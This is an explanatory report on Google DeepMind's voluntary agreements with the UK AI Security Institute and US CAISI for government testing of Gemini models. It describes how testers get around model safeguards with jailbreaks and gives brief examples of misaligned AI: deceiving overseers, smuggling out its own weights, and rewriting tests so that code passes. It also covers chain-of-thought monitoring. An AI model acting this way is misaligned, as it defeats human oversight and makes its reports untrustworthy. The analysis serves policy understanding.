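# Google DeepMind's support for government testing of AI models before release

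## Who tests AI models for governments, and why would a company let them?

Google DeepMind, the Google artificial intelligence laboratory that makes the Gemini models, lets the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine its models for dangers, in some cases before the public can use them. Both are government bodies. Google DeepMind has signed agreements with both, though no law required it to. The agreements bind or name Google LLC, the company the laboratory belongs to.

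The agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-deployment testing means examining such a model before its public release. Government testing is done by a state body. External testing includes government testing and testing by anyone else outside the company, including contractors the company chooses and pays.

### Two institutes with no power to demand a model

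The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. That month the government also hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where eleven countries and the leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, agreed to work together on safety evaluations. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the government department in charge of AI employed a single AI researcher in June 2023; within a year the institute had more than 30 technical staff, and it now has over 100.

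Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government announced at the same time that a new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put the institute under the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister's own staff. Many descriptions of UK AISI, including some of its own, still place it in the old department.

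The American institute has a similar history. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to the news report *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, it signed early memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it see new models and suggest improvements before release. On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift of attention towards the commercial potential of AI, though the institute would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government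 for testing.

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to do so and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* but noted that it is not a regulator. The committee's list of ten gaps in British AI policy includes the lack of powers to access models and to halt a release. Ritchie observes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make the developer do so.

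In a speech in October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said companies should not release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). No statute allowed him to enforce this.

CAISI works on the same basis. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a May 2026 NIST announcement that also covers Microsoft and xAI, describes testing as a collaboration and the resulting product improvements as "voluntary".

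The British position may change. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a discretionary power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. On Smith's account, a model's maker could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on the model. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still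 going through Parliament. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has proposed a more direct approach, a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### What a test before release involves

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it next month. Government testers want to know how much the model would help someone break into a hospital's computers. They ask the model to find a weakness in the software the hospital runs and write a program that exploits it.

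The testers begin with the model as customers would get it, with its safeguards in place: training to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of suspicious users. When the model refuses a request, the testers rephrase it, present it as a classroom exercise, or split it into pieces that look harmless individually. They record how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, which is a trick that gets past the safeguards.

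Next the company supplies a version of the same model with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the testers repeat the task. This time they learn what the model can do. It might find the weakness and write a working attack unaided, or it might offer only what an attacker could have found with a search engine.

Tests of what a model can do without safeguards and tests of the safeguards themselves are hard to interpret separately. Weak safeguards matter little if the model could not carry out the attack even without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, uses tests of dangerous capabilities to decide whether a model needs protective measures, and attacks on those measures to decide whether they suffice. It also cautions that a failed attack by testers is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a real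 criminal may try much harder. To compensate, it recommends giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

Earlier testing gives some reason for this caution. In April 2024, UK AISI tested models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards. Those models are long out of date, so the finding doesn't show how well current safeguards work.

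Anyone can test a public model by opening an account, but government testers need the company's cooperation to test a model that is unreleased or has had its safeguards removed. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with versions that lack safeguards. Testing before release lets the company fix the model, restrict who can use it or delay the launch before attackers have access.

### Misuse, misalignment and the risks left aside

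The hospital example is a case of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The other main danger in the debate is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind set out its thinking on both in an April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that developers would build such systems by 2030. They consider only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to do significant damage to humanity, and argue that developers must prepare for it before there is clear evidence of the danger.

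The paper divides the routes to such harm into four areas by cause, because different causes call for different defences. In misuse, the cause is a hostile user, such as a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the cause is the AI system itself, which does harm knowing that its developer did not intend it. For example, a model might give its human overseers confident, convincing answers that it knows to be false. The paper uses "knowing" loosely. It includes biases that the model absorbed in training and harm that the model makes no effort to hide, so a system can be misaligned without plotting anything.

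The third area is mistakes, in which the system does harm without realising it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and so cause a blackout. (The company's blog post on the paper (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls these accidents.) The last area, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. The areas overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

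They then set aside two of the four kinds of risk, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work on them about as well as it works on human error. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though the authors concede that this is partly because they set the bar for "severe" so high. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that a single AI developer is poorly placed to create.

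That leaves misuse and misalignment, where someone or something is working against the developer. Omitting structural risks is reasonable for a technical paper, but Shah and colleagues do worry that competition could set off a race to the bottom on safety, and they call for broader agreement on standards to prevent it. A public body that tests every leading company's models might help. If Google DeepMind takes its own paper seriously, it therefore has reason to want such a body, beyond any help in finding flaws in Gemini.

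Misuse is also easier to test for than misalignment. A tester can play the part of a hacker and see how far he gets with the model's help. With misalignment, the harmful behavior comes from the model itself, and it may not appear when a tester tries to prompt it.

### Two readings of Google DeepMind's support

The first explanation is that Google DeepMind opens its models to government testers because it is worried about misuse and misalignment. The paper by Shah and colleagues supports this. They recommend separating the people who attack a model's safeguards from those who build them, since a team that does both will share the same blind spots, and they suggest outside partners as one way to do it. Governments make useful partners because they know things about hostile states and criminals that a company does not. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute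 gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes a similar aim of working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before a model is in wide use.

But an outside partner need not be a government, and a contractor under a confidentiality agreement would satisfy the paper's advice. The Frontier Safety Framework, the company's published rules for severe risks, also leaves open whether a government must be involved. On its page about the framework, Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", so where no law requires their involvement, the company decides whether it is appropriate.

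On the second reading, support for testing brings Google goodwill and requires little in return. Google gains a reputation for responsibility and a direct line to officials, and it can limit the access it gives because that access is voluntary. It may also gain protection from stricter rules. Ritchie reports, and rejects, the argument that Britain needs no further regulation of AI models because UK AISI already provides the protection. If lawmakers accept that argument, voluntary testing greatly benefits the companies that take part. This does not show that Google DeepMind signed for that reason, since a company can benefit from a policy it adopted out of conviction.

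Both readings may be partly true. Researchers who fear misalignment can work for a parent company that approves their cooperation with governments only as long as it requires little sacrifice. It is therefore useful to ask how much of Google DeepMind's conduct a company without such fears would also have chosen. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an action that such a company would find too burdensome to take. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether Google DeepMind has sent one.

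The agreements Google DeepMind has signed are the easiest evidence of its support to check. A promise to provide every frontier model before release, with consequences for failing to do so, would be strong evidence, much stronger than a statement of shared intent. The company's memorandum of understanding with the UK is expressly not legally binding.

What the institutes tested matters more for judging a company's motives. A company worried about the risks has reason to hand over its strongest models early and without safeguards, including those it so far uses only internally, and to let testers look for misalignment as well as for ways the models could help hackers. A company that wants goodwill could provide a model a few days before launch, or after it, and still describe the test as cooperation.

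What was published is ambiguous evidence, because there can be good reasons not to publish more. A detailed account of how testers broke a safeguard would help the next attacker, and CAISI's agreements allow for work in classified settings. These reasons do not justify withholding which model a government tested, when it did so and whether it found anything serious.

The strongest evidence that a company takes testing seriously would be a change it made because of a test, and larger changes are better evidence. Fixing a jailbreak that a tester found takes little effort, and a company that cared only about its reputation would do it too. Public relations is a much less likely explanation for delaying a profitable launch or restricting who may use a model. These decisions are also the hardest for outsiders to see, because companies seldom announce a release date until they are sure of meeting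 it.

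## What has Google DeepMind agreed with the UK AI Security Institute?

Google DeepMind first made commitments to the British government on testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Since then, they have become more detailed about joint research, but hardly more specific about when the company must hand over a model.

### Bletchley and Seoul

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, governments and companies agreed a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Google and Google DeepMind as separate participants. The companies and governments "recognised the importance of bringing together governments" and developers to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. They also agreed that these tests should happen before and after a company deploys a model.

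Under the statement, governments would do most of the work. They planned to invest in their own testing staff, share results with one another where it was safe, and ensure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their countries. Developers acknowledged a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" themselves. No company committed in the statement to giving a government access to a model.

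In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government "welcomed commitments" from companies in attendance to work with its new institute so that the institute could test their frontier models before deployment. This is the plainest language on pre-deployment testing in any of the British texts, but it is the host's description of what companies had offered, and it neither names the companies nor gives terms. According to the same summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and some wanted governments to test models early in training.

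Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented the outcome as a change in who judges safety. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he argued against relying on AI companies to "mark their own homework". In the same release, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, welcomed the institute and called for a "collective effort" to develop safety tests. He did not mention access to his company's models, though a press release would not usually set out such terms. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was blunter than most of the guests, saying voluntary commitments would not be "meaningful without more accountability".

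Six months later, in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Google joined, with no separate entry for Google DeepMind. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), deals mainly with how companies manage risk internally. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. If no protective measure could bring the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The company itself sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

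Governments have a much smaller role in the Seoul text. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company could keep that promise by publishing a statement that it involves no government. The companies also agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments, but this does not commit them to making those evaluations possible.

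In Seoul, Google and the other companies committed to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, by both their own staff and external people. This is the firmest wording on the role of outsiders, but Google could meet this commitment by hiring a contractor of its choice.

The Seoul text defines a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google's commitments to consult its home government on thresholds, and to share with it details too sensitive to publish, therefore refer to the US government. UK AISI can still take part as an independent evaluator, as another trusted body, or as a body that the US government considers appropriate. At Bletchley, governments had instead divided the work by where a developer builds its models, which gave Britain a better claim to test the models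 of a laboratory that Hassabis and his co-founders started in London.

### The memorandum of December 2025

Google DeepMind signed its own agreement with the UK government two years after the Bletchley summit. The government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) on 11 December 2025, signed by Hassabis and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary. The parties are Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Google LLC, which the MoU calls "Google DeepMind".

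The MoU covers much more than safety. Its first section is about public services, including a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini based on the national curriculum for England. The second is about science and gives British researchers priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA. The last section mentions UK AISI in two sentences.

In one of them, Google DeepMind agrees to deepen its work with the institute through "enhanced technical information exchange" about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world. The examples include economic effects, emerging security risks and "indicators of accelerating AI progress". This could be very useful to a government, because only the company knows how quickly its next model is coming and how much of its own research AI now performs. Testers cannot learn this by examining a finished model. The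 MoU has no schedule for the exchange and no list of indicators, so the exchange's value depends on what Google DeepMind chooses to share.

The other sentence announces joint research, including work on how well society could withstand the effects of AI, and says that the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The MoU contains nothing else about the institute's access, and it doesn't define the important terms. "Technical access" might mean an ordinary account with higher usage limits, a version of the model without safeguards, or a chance to inspect the model's internal workings. "Frontier models" could include a model that Google so far uses only for its own work, or only models on sale.

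"Priority" is the hardest word to interpret. It could naturally mean that the institute gets models before other people do, which for a new model would be before release. But the science section uses the same word for researchers' access to the company's tools, and the government's press release on the deal, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, refers to scientists' priority access to "existing" models. There it seems to mean a place at the front of the queue for something already available. The word alone is therefore not a promise of pre-deployment testing. The MoU never uses the words "testing" or "evaluation", although testing and evaluation were the whole subject of the Bletchley statement.

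The access clause is worded more firmly than other commitments in the document. Elsewhere Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering expertise, "will explore" the offer for government departments and "will seek to develop" the curriculum version of Gemini. The partnership with UK AISI goes ahead with the company providing access, without a "may" or "explore". The company could have used softer wording here if it had wanted to keep its options open, and it used such wording on matters where it stood to gain customers.

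Under its general terms, the MoU is "voluntary, not legally binding", so the government could not go to court if Google stopped providing access. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, to about the end of 2028. Neither side takes on a financial commitment or a duty to pursue a commercial deal. The MoU also leaves existing and future binding agreements untouched, so the two sides could put stricter terms in a separate contract, but it does not require them to.

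Under the MoU, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates when they compete for public contracts. This matters because the government that might buy Gemini for its civil servants also runs the institute that tests Gemini for dangers. Without such a clause, a rival could complain that Google had gained favour by cooperating, and Google could worry that a bad test result would lose it a contract. The clause sets the formal rule, but it can't stop a minister from thinking well of a company that cooperates.

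### What the memorandum leaves out

The MoU does not list the models it covers, set a minimum time for testing or require Google to provide a model before release. Nor does it oblige anyone to publish results or attach any consequence to a bad one. For example, Google could give UK AISI access to a new Gemini model on the morning of its launch, with every safeguard switched on. If testers found within a week that the model gives substantial help with a serious cyberattack, Google could keep it on sale, and neither side would have to tell the public.

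Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. The MoU has to last three years, and a list of named models would be out of date within months. A duty to publish everything would require publishing working attack methods. The MoU could not create a power to block a release, because that would need an act of Parliament. The lack of legal force also suits the government, which may want to change its plans for AI in schools or laboratories without facing a legal claim from Google.

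These explanations don't account for the missing commitment on timing. The two sides could have written that Google would provide each new frontier model some number of weeks before launch. That commitment would not go out of date, reveal secrets or require legislation, and it could have been included in the same non-binding document. It would have taken up the commitments that Britain said it had welcomed at Bletchley. It is hard to tell from outside why it is missing. Google may have refused it, or the officials, after two years of testing, may have seen no need to ask.

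The text is non-binding but can still put some pressure on the company. Hassabis signed it himself and the government published it, so refusing to provide access would embarrass both him and Google. DeepMind staff who want more time for outside testing can also cite it to colleagues who want to launch. But the pressure works only if somebody notices that the company has failed to comply, and the terms are so vague that this would be hard to establish.

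The government's press release was mostly about growth, clean energy, public services and an automated laboratory that Google DeepMind planned to open in Britain in 2026 to look for new superconductors. In it, the government described the expanded work with the institute as "foundational research" and did not mention the access clause.

### A separate agreement on research

On the same day, Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced another MoU, between the two of them, that covers only research. The institute's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, presents this agreement as part of the broader partnership with the department and as an addition to existing work on "frontier model testing".

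According to Google DeepMind's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the two sides will publish joint reports and hold technical discussions, and the company will share "proprietary models, data and ideas" to speed up the work. The institute's shorter description mentions shared data and ideas but not models, perhaps only for brevity. Researchers often need access that customers don't get, and a company might be more willing to grant it for a joint paper than for a test whose result could embarrass it.

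Isaac and Larter describe three research topics. The first is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. For example, a model told to repair a program until it passes a set of checks might write that it would be quicker to change the checks. A person or another AI system reading this could catch the problem before the model acts. The company and the institute had already worked on such monitoring with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, in a paper whose title calls it a "new and fragile opportunity". How far it helps against misalignment depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing, a question covered in the discussion of misalignment tests.

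Another topic is what the company calls "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but the person still ends up worse off. The name is a little misleading, because the model needs no hidden aim to cause this harm. For example, a chatbot might give a lonely user the companionship he asks for every evening until he stops seeing his friends.

The economic research will simulate real work tasks. Experts will check and score the tasks, then sort them by qualities such as complexity and how well they represent a job. The researchers hope to use the results to predict long-term effects on the labour market. The institute's announcement lists this topic and the monitoring of reasoning as "initial" areas, and does not mention the social and emotional work. The list is introduced with the word "include", so the omission need not mean that the two sides disagreed.

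The three topics in the research MoU do not include hacking or weapons, the dangers that a government is best placed to judge, although Isaac and Larter do mention "security and safety research" in general terms. Two of the topics concern gradual effects on society, which fall largely outside the severe misuse and misalignment that the April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues concentrates on. This does not imply neglect of the graver risks, because the MoU is in addition to the testing, where those risks would come up. However, the MoU is not evidence of how seriously Google takes government tests.

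### "To test our most capable models"

Google DeepMind's strongest statement about British testing appears outside both agreements. Isaac and Larter write that the company has partnered with the institute since its start in November 2023 "to test our most capable models". Taken at face value, this describes an established practice that has covered the company's most capable models for as long as the institute has existed.

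There is good reason to believe the core of this claim. The institute refers in its own announcement to two years of partnership and existing work on testing, and a government body has no obvious motive to invent tests. Whether the claim holds for each leading Gemini model depends on the record of particular tests.

As a statement of policy, the sentence is weaker than it sounds. It describes past testing, so it does not commit the company to testing its next model. The phrase "our most capable models" would be accurate even if the company had tested only its best model each year with the institute. The sentence also leaves out when the tests took place, so they could have happened after launch.

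Google DeepMind's public statement that it tests its most capable models with UK AISI still gives outsiders something to hold the company to. If it launched a new flagship model without the institute's involvement and this became known, it would have to explain why. A vaguer statement would have been safer for a company that saw the relationship only as good publicity. Isaac and Larter also name private firms that test Gemini, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode, so the institute is one of several outside testers the company can mention when it describes its precautions.

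Other companies have sometimes been more open about what the institute did for them. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute welcomed accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of their voluntary work with it on safeguards. The page doesn't mention Google, though Google may still have done similar work.

### What changed in 2026

The MoU did not need renewing in 2026, but events that year tested the idea behind it. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official explained the request with "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.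 Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

The request lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed course and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the US government and developers it did not name.

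Neither Stan nor the Straits Times names Google among the companies that received the request, but the official's reasoning would also apply to Google, since it is an American company like OpenAI. If the White House had asked, Google could have withheld its models from the institute for as long as the US government wanted without breaking the MoU, because the MoU is voluntary and does not define "priority" in relation to another government's claims. The Seoul definition of a home government supports the same conclusion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. The MoU does not change that for Google's models, because it records Google's willingness to provide access but has no provision for the US government objecting.

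In July 2026 the government broke up the department for which Kendall had signed. She signed on behalf of the Crown, so the reorganisation need not end the agreement, but some of the people who must make its vague terms work have moved since negotiating them.

That autumn Google DeepMind also joined the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that the British government announced on 24 October. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, together with trusted access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research, and the company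 "will look to provide" trusted access to frontier Gemini models and specialised science models. The announcement gives no monetary value for Google DeepMind's contribution. The lab's researchers would use Gemini to defend against disease, while UK AISI remains responsible for testing Gemini itself for dangers.

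## What has Google DeepMind agreed with the US government?

Google DeepMind signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026. That summer, the White House set up a second scheme, led by security agencies, in which Google seems to take part. The text of neither arrangement is public, so they are harder to describe than Google DeepMind's agreement with the British government, which is vague but published.

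### August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign, Google does not

In August 2024 CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies agreed to give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on its suggested improvements. The briefing also notes two weaknesses in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

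Google was the most obvious absentee, and neither Google nor the institute appears to have explained publicly why. Google probably didn't oppose government testing itself, since by its own account Google DeepMind had been testing models with UK AISI since November 2023. It may have disliked the American terms, its lawyers may have been slower, or it may have let the institute test models without an announced agreement. For about 20 months, Google's two main American rivals had publicly agreed to let the US government test their models before release, and Google had not.

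### The agreement of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These built on its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI then had agreements with five American developers.

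Under the new agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after release and carries out related research. The later evaluations matter because companies often update released models and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

NIST said that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. It was describing what developers in general had done by the day of the announcement, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly announced agreements. The statement does not commit Google to supplying Gemini this way.

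The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. If an Energy Department expert wanted to test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, the questions and the correct answers might be secret, in which case the expert could not enter them on an ordinary company server. Staff from several agencies can take part in evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency.

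Besides encouraging voluntary product improvements, the agreements are meant to promote information sharing and give officials a better understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The interest in competition has little to do with safety, since a government that wants to know how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones would find access to Gemini useful even if the model were harmless.

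CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This figure is little evidence that CAISI had tested Gemini, because CAISI did not break it down by company and gave it on the day it announced Google's agreement.

### What outsiders cannot know about the terms

The text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which Google models it covers or how long CAISI has to test each one before launch. They also don't know whether Google must remove a model's safeguards when CAISI asks, or whether the agreement covers models that Google uses only internally. The announcement does not specify whether CAISI may publish its findings or share them with UK AISI, how either side can end the agreement, or whether any of it is legally binding.

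Google's American commitment is clearer than its British one about testing, because CAISI says it will conduct "pre-deployment evaluations", whereas the British MoU never mentions testing. But CAISI is summarising an unpublished contract or memorandum to which it is a party. NIST says the agreements "enable" evaluation before release, which is weaker than a duty to submit every new model. Google might be able to withhold a model from testing without breaking the agreement.

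CAISI was told to take down its announcement summarizing the agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House was working out its own AI policy, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Axios did not report that the agreements had lapsed.

### Why Washington changed its mind

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to it so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new users and the government.

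Until then the administration had shown little interest in tests that might slow the industry down. At the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, met once with technology and security companies and once with trade groups to discuss the dangers of advanced models, including Mythos. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

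On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before they reached the market. The news was confirmed to Nextgov/FCW the next day, according to its article *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware described the plan as a possible mandatory review prompted by Mythos.

CAISI announced its agreement with Google DeepMind that same day. The timing suggests that Mythos sped up the agreements, though talks with three companies must have taken some time and nobody has said when they began. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, so the new ones did not improve oversight of Mythos. They would help if the next model of that kind came from Google, Microsoft or xAI. Three companies signing at once also suggests that the government pushed for the agreements, and officials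 were already considering a compulsory scheme when Google joined this voluntary one, so its signature is weaker evidence that it believes in such testing.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order in May, with the heads of leading AI companies beside him. According to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026), he called off the event after several of them, invited at the last minute, could not attend, though he officially gave a different reason. He signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

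To see how the process should work, suppose Google is developing a new Gemini model that turns out to be very good at hacking.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Google learns the result only if the agencies consider it appropriate to share. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train a model to the test and for hostile states to learn what worries American officials. But Google may have trouble predicting which models will be covered, and nobody outside the government can check whether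 the NSA applies the threshold fairly.

Google can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If the model qualifies, Google can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are a maximum, so two days would also fit the wording. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

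Google and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have a similar tool. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

In the last step, Google decides whether to release the model. The order rules out using its testing provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client note *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, reads the order as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of when they launch. If the NSA found the Gemini model alarming, Google could still release it without breaking the order.

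This process covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it gave expert help with a biological weapon or deceived its overseers. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards security. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

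### A framework that only the companies have seen

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework through which companies would take part. On 3 August a White House official said it had been ready on time, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Google therefore had some chance to influence the rules that would apply to Gemini, while the public and most smaller developers did not.

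White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the order requires the benchmark to be classified but does not require the framework to be kept secret. The order does not require the framework to be published either. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to Google because it has promised UK AISI "priority technical access".

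Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials reportedly want it as close to launch-ready as possible.

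Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of what the public will get, because safeguards and late training can change its behaviour. But problems found at that stage take more work to fix, and testers learn little about earlier versions that the company may already have been using internally. If Google follows this guidance, the government would see Gemini late in its development.

The reported limits on access could be more demanding. During the review, submitted models are to be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to limit their use of a model while the government examines it. That could interrupt research at Google if its engineers already relied on the new model. But the phrase could also refer to government employees,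 as a precaution against leaks, and it is impossible to tell without the text.

### Has Google joined?

Google has probably agreed to the arrangement, though no company or official has clearly confirmed it. Nolan reported that the companies at the White House meeting, including Google, agreed to it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also names Google among the companies taking part. But *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the White House did not announce any agreements after the meeting. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director discussed the programme later that month without naming the participating companies.

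The US review of Gemini 4 Argon, a later Google model, and Google's part in drafting the framework are consistent with Google having joined. But "joined" could mean anything from general support to a promise to submit every model that might qualify. The September safety pact between Trump and leading AI companies is a separate set of voluntary commitments.

### How voluntary is it?

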